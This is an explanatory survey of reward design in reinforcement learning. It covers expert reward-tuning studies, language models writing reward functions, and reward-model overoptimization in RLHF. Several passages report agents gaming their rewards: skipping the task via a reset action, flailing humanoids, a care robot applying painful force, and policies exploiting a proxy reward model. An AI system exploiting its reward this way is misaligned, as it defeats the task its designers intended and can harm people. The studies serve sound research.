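The task is adapted from one in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). An agent spends 200 steps on a grid of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 squares. Food and water are in two different corners, chosen at random, and walls block some moves. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating relieves its hunger for one step. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

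The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is to go to the water when thirsty, and otherwise to go to the food and eat.

The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write them as a list:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The list [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the task metric, since it gives 1 point for every step without hunger. Any other kind of list adds guidance, such as a reward for not being thirsty, which draws the agent to the water.

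### The same numbers under different training settings

Booth and colleagues built 5,196 lists from nine values between −1 and 1, leaving out those that obviously favour staying at the water. For each list, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a Q-value for each action. They scored each list by the number of steps without hunger over all of training, so lists that helped the agent learn sooner scored higher.

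They repeated this with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25. The learning rate is the fraction of the way that each new experience moves an estimate towards the new value.

They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. These take minutes to train each agent, so the researchers used only 107 lists, all written by experts in the study described below.

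If some reward functions were better than others regardless of setting, their ranking would stay much the same from one setting to the next. Booth and colleagues measured the similarity between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, a tau of 0.1 means that the two rankings put 55% of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

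| Settings compared | Lists | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 | 46% to 50% |

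The list [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is one of the extreme cases. Agents trained with it averaged about 94,300 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and only 12,600 at 0.99, over 1,000 agents per setting. The discounted sum of an endless run of −1s is −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99. If the agent's estimates start near zero, they have to drop much further at 0.99, so the agent probably spent far longer trying poor actions, as happened in Müller and Kudenko's grid when the estimates started too high.

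Some of the disorder in the rankings must be due to chance, because each score is an average over only ten agents. The list [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first comparison. When Booth and colleagues ran it 30 more times, it averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The gap shrank by almost half, as expected for a case chosen for being extreme, but remained very large.

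### Overfitting a reward function

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it fits its training examples well but does poorly on new ones. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to reward functions. A reward function overfits a training set-up if it does better than another reward function in that set-up but worse on average across a wider range of set-ups.

The two lists below each came top at one learning rate. The scores are averages over 1,000 agents.

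| List | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,100 | 53,800 | 75,900 |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05] | 87,400 | 76,700 | 82,000 |

A designer who tested only at a learning rate of 0.05 would choose the upper list, but its score drops by nearly half at 0.25. The lower list is better for someone who doesn't yet know which rate they will use.

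The upper list describes the task correctly. The reward it gives is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so neither change alters the ranking of policies. Overfitting here concerns how easily an algorithm learns from the numbers, not whether they describe the right task.

Tuning rewards by trial and error also makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. Someone who tested DDQN against A2C with the reward values [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] would conclude that DDQN is far better. But A2C did best of all on the plain task metric, which that test would have left out. Booth and colleagues have the same concern about experiments that remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps. If the designer tuned the reward with the component in place, a drop in performance after removing it may only show that the reward no longer fits.

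### Thirty experts, one hour each

Booth and colleagues then recruited 30 people at four US research universities and watched them do the tuning. They counted people as experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course covering it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose the four values, an algorithm and its settings. They could train as many agents as time allowed and watch the task metric on a graph. The ten whose submissions performed best earned a $10 bonus.

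Almost all the experts (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. The experts tried an average of 4.1 different lists of four numbers.

The researchers calculated the best policy under each expert's list and discount factor, then compared its task metric with the best achievable, so luck in training could not affect the result. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 lists passed, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 experts (53%) had submitted a reward function under which a perfect learner would do the wrong thing in at least some layouts.

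The random layouts may have hidden the problem from some experts. The program drew a new layout for each agent, and a third of the possible layouts had food and water in opposite corners. An expert who trained four agents had about one chance in five of never seeing such a layout.

To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues studied the 22 experts who had tried several lists and submitted one that passed at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every list these experts had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. In 15 cases (68%), a list the expert had rejected beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger under at least one algorithm. One expert had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

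I would put less weight on the 68% than on the 53%. Over 5,000 episodes, 20,000 steps is 4 of the 200 steps in each episode, and testing several rejected lists with three algorithms gave many chances for one to score higher than the chosen list. When the researchers instead averaged each list's score over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 experts (46%) had overfitted.

### Why an agent would drink for ever

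Most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each state was. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. Because they thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, they gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. These numbers rank the states quite sensibly, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and with these numbers the best policy is to stand at the water and drink until the episode ends.

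In the harder 4-by-4 layout, the food is 9 steps from the water. An agent that drinks at every step is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. An agent that leaves for the food earns 0.3 per step on the way, eats for about ten steps before thirst returns, then walks back hungry and thirsty at −1 per step.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
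| Walk to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Last meal, as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back to the water | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 28 | | 2.35 |
| Drinking for the same time | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

That is the result of a successful trip. The agent has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking 9 steps without becoming thirsty, and otherwise it has to turn back without eating. With the failed trips included, foraging averages about −0.08 points per step. It would also keep the agent free of hunger for about 45 of the 200 steps, while the agent at the water would be hungry for all of them. When food and water are only 3 steps apart, the two policies nearly tie, at about 0.32 for foraging and 0.30 for drinking.

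Changing the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.3 to 0 isn't enough to make the agent forage. Drinking then earns nothing, but foraging averages −0.2 per step because of the walks back, so the agent still stays at the water. If the other three values stayed the same, this reward would have to fall below about −0.32. If it were 0, the penalty for being hungry and thirsty would have to shrink from 1 to less than 0.5. (These figures ignore discounting.) Whether a value is too high depends on the other three and on the distance between two corners, which a designer doesn't consider when scoring one state at a time.

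Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this did not always prevent mistakes. One remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, and that a penalty for being both would make this worse. That expert still chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. By the same arithmetic, drinking earns 0.5 per step with these values, while foraging earns about 0.62 when the corners are close and 0.39 when they are far apart. Consistent with this, Booth and colleagues found that the function worked with neighbouring corners and failed with opposite ones.

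Earlier research had found the same habit in non-experts who taught agents by giving them feedback.

### How far one grid world goes

The study shows that people trained in reinforcement learning can get four numbers wrong in a task with a known metric and a handful of states, but not how often professionals do. Participants had only an hour, some were students, and someone who works on one robot for a year learns its quirks. On the other hand, a real robot's reward function has many more terms, and usually no calculation can prove it wrong. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task, and that they could write down its true metric, which is often the hard part.

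In a later experiment in the same grid world, practitioners had similar trouble with an easier task. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 practitioners only to choose the better of two reward functions. When they had only the two formulas and a ranking of 12 recorded episodes, which stood in for a domain expert's preferences, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance.

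They did much better, at 93%, when they also saw a score for each function. The score is again Kendall's tau, this time between the expert's ranking of episodes and the ranking by return. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car that earns 10 for a successful drive, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

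The improvement partly follows from the set-up, because the researchers generated the expert's ranking from the task metric. A real expert's ranking would contain errors and take time to produce. Still, asking people to rank whole episodes, unlike asking them to score states, fits the way an agent adds up rewards.

A check of this kind, or even an exact calculation of the best policy, cannot catch every failure. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents earned reward for satisfying built-in needs and could reset those needs with an easy action. Solving the task was the best policy under the reward function, but the agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task.

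### Simulated arms that tolerate almost any weights

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, reached a more cheerful conclusion. They trained over 500 policies to move a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, at 12 to 72 hours of computing each. In the main task the arm has to press whichever of four buttons matches a colour on a screen. In others it holds a fingertip inside a sphere, or follows a moving one. The reward at each step was

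bonus weight × task bonus − distance weight × distance to the target − effort weight × effort

The success rate was under 25% with either the distance penalty or the bonus alone, and nearly perfect with both. With only the penalty, the finger went to the right button and touched its side without pressing it. With only the bonus, the arm mostly learned to press a single button.

The sizes of the weights mattered much less. Without an effort penalty, every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success, though the largest took twice as long to learn as a weight of 8. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 made hardly any difference either. (Selder and colleagues describe that range as three orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 100.)

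Selder and colleagues' results differ from those of Booth and colleagues partly because the teams varied different things. Selder and colleagues changed one weight at a time around a formula that already worked, and every term kept its sensible sign. Booth and colleagues' 5,196 lists include combinations few designers would write, such as [−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5], which penalises the agent for being neither hungry nor thirsty. Selder and colleagues also measured whether the final policy succeeded, while the grid-world scores covered the whole of training, so slow learning lowered them. Selder and colleagues did not test whether weights chosen for one learning algorithm suit another.

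The tasks also differ. Bringing a finger to a button and pressing it are parts of one movement, so an arm that improves on one term seldom has to give up much of the other, and the ratio between them hardly matters. In the grid world, the agent can collect the reward for not being thirsty only by staying near the water, away from the food, so the ratio determines where it goes.

Selder and colleagues' own exceptions fit this account.

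- Effort conflicts with movement. With effort weights above 10, under three of the four effort formulas they tried, the arm could not do the button task or could press only the nearest button. The Solo12 robot stood still for the same reason.
- A very small bonus is not worth pursuing. At a weight of 0.25, the arm approached the buttons but typically failed to press them. A press also starts the next trial, with a new button to reach, so it brings the next distance penalties forward.
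- Some bonuses pay repeatedly. In the button task, an arm earns the bonus at most ten times per episode, so a weight of 8 yields up to 80 points. In the tracking task, it earns the bonus at every moment the fingertip is inside the sphere, about 200 times in ten seconds, and the same weight yields up to 1,600. Tracking got worse at a weight of 8 and was good between 0.125 and 1. Selder and colleagues suspect the larger total is the reason.

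They advise starting with the distance term and the bonus, keeping the bonus small if the agent can earn it more than once, and adding an effort penalty only if the arm trembles. They tried this on a typing task, and the arm reached an error rate under 10% in 2 million training steps. Earlier researchers had needed 5 million steps and a two-stage training schedule. This is still trial and error, but each change is meant to fix a particular fault in the arm's behaviour.

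### When tuning is legitimate

Knox and colleagues object to trial-and-error design on principle as well as for its results. The reward function defines the task, so adjusting it until one learning algorithm succeeds changes the task to suit that algorithm. They also point out that designers usually judge each candidate function after a short training run, then train the final agent for much longer without having tested the function under those conditions.

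They accept two kinds of tuning. A designer can tune a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true reward, because shaping helps the agent learn and isn't part of the task. A designer can also correct the true reward after watching an agent and changing their mind about what the task is. For example, if a trained car brakes so hard that its passengers feel sick, the designer may realise that comfort should have counted all along. Adding a comfort term is then a correction, but halving the collision penalty because training has stalled is not.

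Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm, like the learning rate. In the grid world, the designer would judge every agent by [0, 0, 1, 1] and tune a separate list for training with each algorithm. An expert whose training list rewarded endless drinking would then see the agent score near zero on the first list. Among the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied in full, eight used shaping rewards, and none of the eight teams stated which part of its formula was shaping and which was the task.

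## Language models that write and tune reward functions

In the grid-world study, each expert tried about four sets of numbers in an hour. A language model can write a whole reward function in seconds, and a fast simulator can train agents on many of them in parallel, so researchers have begun to automate the trial and error.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later work followed, using GPT-4 to write and revise reward functions. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward function. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a policy on each one, scores the policies with the task metric, and returns the best reward function to GPT-4 with a training report. The report lists the task metric and the value of every reward term at intervals during training, which can reveal, for example,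 that a penalty never changed. GPT-4 then writes 16 revisions, and the loop repeats for five rounds.

Writing many drafts of a reward function protects against bugs. If each draft independently had a 50% chance of failing to run, the chance that all 16 drafts failed would be about 1 in 65,000.

The resulting reward functions beat those written by researchers on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The researchers' functions had an advantage because the training settings had been tuned to suit them. But the search tried 80 candidates in each of five runs per task and chose among them with the same metric used for the comparison.

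### A penalty that shrinks as the fault grows

Ma and colleagues print one of the model's reward functions, for a robot hand that turns an object to a target angle. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip as a positive term, so the hand earned more by keeping away. After revision, the formula was

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty

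The code calculates closeness as e^(−10 × distance) and limits it to between 0 and 1, which has no effect because the exponential already lies in that range. The spin penalty is 0 up to a speed of 0.5 and e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above that.

| Spin speed | Spin penalty | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.016 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | −0.0001 |

A slow drift therefore lowers the reward far more than a wild spin does. The three terms have sensible names, and the fault is visible only in the formula. A search that keeps whatever raises the task metric will not select against such a term if it does no harm on that task. Some of the best functions in *Eureka* correlated negatively with the human-written ones.

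### One round in detail

Researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic built the BIRD benchmark to compare Eureka with its successors (*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 2026). They divide the reward-design loop into five stages: writing reward functions, checking the code, training policies, judging the policies, and choosing which function to revise.

In one example, a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and all eight passed the code check. The program then trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka's rule is to keep only the function that produced the best policy, which the model revises after seeing how its terms for reaching, pressing and centring changed during training. The loop needs so much computing because the code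 check can't show which functions work, so each one has to be tested by training a policy.

### Which parts of the loop help

The team compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward function.

| Method | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises only the best function of each round |
| REvolve | Keeps several separate populations and combines functions within them |
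| R* | Moves terms from one function to another and refits their numbers |
| RF-Agent | Keeps a tree of past attempts and can return to earlier ones |
| CARD | Writes one function per round and skips training if it ranks stored failures above successes |
| RDA | Has a vision-language model rate images of the robot, without using the task metric |

Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA beat it on the fourth. Otherwise, no method consistently outperformed another.

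The team also switched 30 design choices on one at a time, in up to three of the methods and on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four turns of the search
- giving it feedback in summarised form
- ranking candidates by task success
- testing each policy as it was when its own reward peaked, rather than at the end of training.

With 30 tests at the usual 95% level, chance alone would make about one choice look helpful, so finding four is probably not just chance. Feedback on each reward term was not one of the four, although Ma and colleagues found that removing it lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6%. The difference may come from the tasks or from the much stronger language model.

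Combining simple choices also worked well. The team started from RDA, tried 24 variations on four tasks, and kept the best. Across all 21 tasks, that recipe came second, and a version of it that ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward came first. The order stayed the same when the team left out the four tasks used for tuning.

### Later rounds mostly adjust the weights

Each extra round of revision brought a smaller improvement. The team says this is because most of the functions are weighted sums and the model mainly changes the coefficients after the first round.

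The team measured how far each function was from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means that two functions have the same best policies, and unrelated functions are about 0.7 apart. On the robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods measured produced functions that started at about 0.2 and stayed there or moved slightly farther away over five rounds of revision. Functions closer to the benchmark's reward did not produce better policies. The search had found reward values that were easier to learn from, which is the kind of tuning that Booth and colleagues would keep separate from the definition of the task.

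The prompts encourage the model to change the weights. *CoRe* (2026) tells the model to rewrite the whole function if the task score stays near zero, and to rescale any term that is much larger than the others. Rescaling makes sense when a shaping term is so large that the other terms have little effect, but a large term is not always a mistake. For example, a self-driving car's collision penalty may have to be about 1,000 times the total reward for the route, and a model that followed the instruction would shrink it.

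### High scores for unnatural and dangerous behaviour

A language model's search for a reward function is limited by the measure that ranks the candidates. Ma and colleagues showed this with a simulated humanoid runner. When a person, rather than the program, wrote the feedback, the runner became slower but steadier, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it to the runner with the best score.

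Two members of the BIRD team watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and how natural its behaviour was. Among 67 clips of humanoids that had to walk or crawl, nine earned at least 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing their limbs. To test whether training was the cause, the team wrote two control programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the benchmark's reward function was at fault.

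A simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch also earned a high reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward includes terms for contact force, but it is summed over the 1,000 steps of an episode, so the total can probably stay high despite a brief moment of very high force.

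Both raters were authors of the paper. They did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. On clips they both rated, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 for task completion and 0.54 for naturalness, based on only 24 and 17 clips respectively. The team picked clips to cover a range of scores, so the study cannot show how often these methods produce strange behaviour. The low naturalness ratings for the humanoids are more reliable, since 70 of 73 were the lowest possible score.

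Replacing the human raters with a model does not solve the problem. The vision-language model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as the humans' ratings for poor policies, but nearly twice as far off as the humans' for good policies, where telling candidates apart matters most in a search.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. It addresses robots such as a mechanical dog that earns reward for moving forward by pulling itself along on its front legs while its hind legs drag. The system gives the language model written critiques of videos and a record of every earlier attempt. On three gaits, people preferred its robots to those of earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a range from a tie to a modest lead. Automatic video raters gave one earlier method 3.94 out of 5 for trotting, although its measured gait score was 0%. That score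 is the product of four quantities, including survival and foot coordination.

### A racing agent's reward

GT Sophy is a reinforcement-learning agent that beat top human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the terms of GT Sophy's reward function, which experts refined over time.

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
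| Progress | Reward for distance gained along the track |
| Off course | Penalty for the time any tyre spends off the course |
| Wall | Penalty for hitting a wall |
| Collision at fault | Penalty that grows with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Any collision | Constant penalty |
| Passing | Reward for gaining a place, penalty for losing one |
| Steering change | Penalty for large, sudden turns of the wheel |
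| Steering history | Penalty for changing direction many times in a short period |

The passing term penalizes the agent for losing ground, which the bicycle's reward did not. Without this penalty, an agent could let a rival through and overtake it again for more reward. One collision term squares the speed difference, so a crash at 10 metres per second counts 400 times as much as a nudge at 0.5. The other, a constant penalty, is needed to discourage nudges.

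The automated method had no task metric. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, was told only to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds it wrote ten reward functions, and the program trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model compared the agents in pairs, and a person then commented on the winner.

The researchers evaluated the final agents in races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting from last place. They moved an agent to last place if it spent more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten runs of the method stayed within these limits, and three placed better than GT Sophy on average. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten runs stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. The best agent finished an average of 243 metres from the leading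 car, compared with 318 metres for GT Sophy. The comparison is biased towards the automated method because it uses the best of ten runs, and towards GT Sophy because the limits came from its own agents.

All 200 generated functions rewarded progress and discouraged collisions and leaving the track. They differed more in their weights than in their terms. The researchers therefore took the functions from two poor runs and changed only the weights, until each function's rewards on a set of recorded races correlated almost perfectly with those of the best generated function. After retraining, one agent improved, while the other placed higher but collided more.

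Rare events may explain the second result. Suppose the progress reward varies evenly between 0 and 1, and a collision, which loses 1 point, happens on one step in 1,000. A reward function with no collision penalty would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the original. Two functions can therefore match almost perfectly over ordinary driving and still differ greatly in how they reward collisions.

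### Measuring agreement with a person's preferences

The score that helped practitioners choose between reward functions in the grid world was the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories (records of single episodes) with the ranking by return. Its full formula allows for ties:

coefficient = (A − D) / √((A + D + T₁)(A + D + T₂))

A is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and D is the number they rank in opposite ways. T₁ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and T₂ is the number that only the person ties.

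The coefficient was 0.67 for the car that earns 10 for arriving and loses 50 for a crash, because the person prefers staying parked to a 10% chance of a crash, but the reward function does not rank staying parked higher. Raising the crash penalty changes the coefficient.

| Crash penalty | Expected return of the gamble | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 0 (tied with staying parked) | 0.91 |
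| 100 | −1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −91 | 1 |

The designer learns from this, without training an agent, that a penalty of 50 is too small. However, the coefficient is the same for all penalties above 90, because the person ranked only one gamble. If the person also preferred staying parked to a 1% chance of a crash, the penalty would have to exceed 990.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the trajectories in each compared pair start from the same distribution of states. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves it unchanged. A reward function with a perfect coefficient may therefore still be hard for an agent to learn from.

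The practitioners in their study also found the work easier when they could see the coefficient. They rated the workload 1.96 with it and 3.19 without it on a seven-point scale. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then gave practitioners a harder task. Eleven people set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. All of them saw the returns for 15 pairs of landings and which landing in each pair an expert preferred, and six also saw the coefficient after every change.

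Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The second group had only five members, and its standard error was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. The difference was statistically significant, but one more person with successful weights in that group would have changed the result considerably. The group with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, though its members still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other group.

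The coefficient also needs many comparisons to be useful. The Gran Turismo method used it to discard half of each round's reward functions before training. The coefficient's predictions were clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons, but the method collected ten per round over four rounds, so the filter probably contributed little.

Adjusting weights by hand was still laborious, so the 2026 study also used a program to choose weights that maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In Gran Turismo, the researchers ranked recorded races from aggressive to timid and used the program to set two weights, leaving the rest of the reward function unchanged.

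| Driving style | Weight on overtaking | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 |

The timid agents had fewer collisions than agents trained on the default weights but finished in worse positions. The aggressive agents collided and left the track more often than the default agents but did not finish significantly higher.

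## Two experiments that limit a learned reward in language models

Muslimani and colleagues used a program to set reward weights to match a person's ranking of races. Developers of chat models do something similar on a much larger scale when they train a reward model to score answers, using many thousands of choices between answers. A score that agrees with those choices can still be unsafe to maximise, because training searches for whatever answer scores highest, and that answer may be unlike any in the comparisons.

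Two experiments tested ways to keep training from pushing a learned reward too far. One set thresholds on two signals, and the other flattened the top of a single reward.

### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization in language models, which happens when training pushes a proxy past the point where it still helps. Human ratings cost too much to collect throughout training, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on most of its choices. They then trained language models to score well with one of the smaller models, the proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

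They also tried best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. A program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A short formula fitted the gold score in each case, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β, half the distance at which the gain returns to zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and returns to zero at 16. Drawing n answers produces a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 150 answers and losing the whole gain takes about 24 million. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

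Random errors in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points above average on the gold score. The other 2 points are noise, but the gold score still rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that something else must contribute to the fall.

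Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured a likely cause of over-optimization. They separated answers into two groups: those in which the reward model's training data supports every word choice, and those with at least one unsupported choice. They paired each answer with one from the starting model and checked whether the proxy and a gold model preferred the same one. The two agreed in about 76% of pairs for supported answers but only 58%, slightly better than chance, for unsupported ones. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

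An imperfect proxy does not always cause this. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy still ranks the answers correctly if it adds the same constant to every true score. The damage depends on whether the errors fall on answers that training favours.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping training would, but didn't raise the score reached at a given KL divergence. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

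### Two signals for dialogue

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimization with two proxies at once. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Both proxies compare the model's line with the one in the original transcript.

- The METEOR score measures how closely the two lines match in words, synonyms and phrasing.
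- The intent score is 1 if a trained classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as giving information or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

The usual approach adds the two signals with fixed weights. Both signals can stop being useful when training pushes them far enough, even though neither is a model of human preferences.

For the task metric, Moskovitz and colleagues averaged three other measures of similarity to the original line with three measures of how varied the text is. They chose these measures so that both signals would eventually stop improving the metric, not because the measures reflect what people like. The experiment can therefore test a remedy for overoptimization, but it can't show how often overoptimization occurs.

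They first trained policies on one signal at a time, with no KL penalty, and repeated each run five times. In both cases the task metric rose with the signal and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point.

Two proxy points found separately can both be wrong if the scores rise together. Suppose the two scores are a and b, and the quality of the text is 10a − a² + 4b − b². Quality is highest at a = 5 and b = 2, where it is 29. If training on a alone raises b by the same amount, quality becomes 14a − 2a², which peaks at a = 3.5. The designer would conclude that a stops helping at 3.5, although quality falls after that point because b is far past its best value of 2. Training on b alone also produces a peak at 3.5. A designer who used both measured points would get a quality of 24.5.

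Moskovitz and colleagues avoided this by fitting a curved surface to the data from all ten runs, with the two signals as its horizontal axes and the task metric as its height. They used the highest point of the surface as the joint proxy point, which differed from the pair of points found separately. Setting the thresholds there, at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, produced better results in later training.

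### How a threshold sets a weight

Once the designer has thresholds, training should raise each signal to its threshold and then stop. Moskovitz and colleagues wrote this as a constrained problem:

maximise v₀, subject to v₁ ≥ θ₁ and v₂ ≥ θ₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the policy's average intent and METEOR scores, θ₁ and θ₂ are their thresholds, and v₀ is minus the KL divergence from the starting model. This objective minimises drift from the starting model while requiring the scores to meet their thresholds, whereas the usual objective maximises reward minus a penalty for drift. Without the thresholds, the best policy would be the starting model itself.

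A standard technique, Lagrangian relaxation, turns the conditions into terms of a sum. Each condition gets a multiplier, μ, which cannot be negative:

L = v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multipliers to lower it. If the intent score is below its threshold, the first bracket is negative, so a larger μ₁ lowers L and the multiplier grows. If the score is above its threshold, a smaller μ₁ lowers L, and the multiplier shrinks until it reaches zero. Multiplying out the brackets shows what this does to the reward:

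L = (v₀ + μ₁v₁ + μ₂v₂) − (μ₁θ₁ + μ₂θ₂)

The policy has no influence on the last bracket. At any moment, then, it trains on an ordinary weighted sum in which the multipliers are the weights. Each multiplier moves by a step size times the shortfall, θ − v. With a step size of 5 and a starting weight of 0.5, the intent weight might develop like this:

| Average intent score | Shortfall from 0.48 | New weight |
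|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.03 | 1.05 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 0.52 | −0.04 | 0.85 |

The designer sets a target for each signal, and training adjusts the signal's relative weight to keep it there. Developers use the same method for length penalties on reasoning models and safety constraints on chat models.

The multipliers don't always settle, as the cleaning robot with a limit of one breakage in every two episodes shows. Let μ be the penalty for a breakage, with 1 point for each room. While μ is below 1, the robot is always hasty, so it breaks too much and μ rises. Once μ is above 1, the robot is always careful, so it breaks less than the limit allows and μ falls. Over a long run these phases average out to the ideal mixture, but at any moment the robot is either hasty or careful. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the theory guarantees only the average over training,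 not the final policy.

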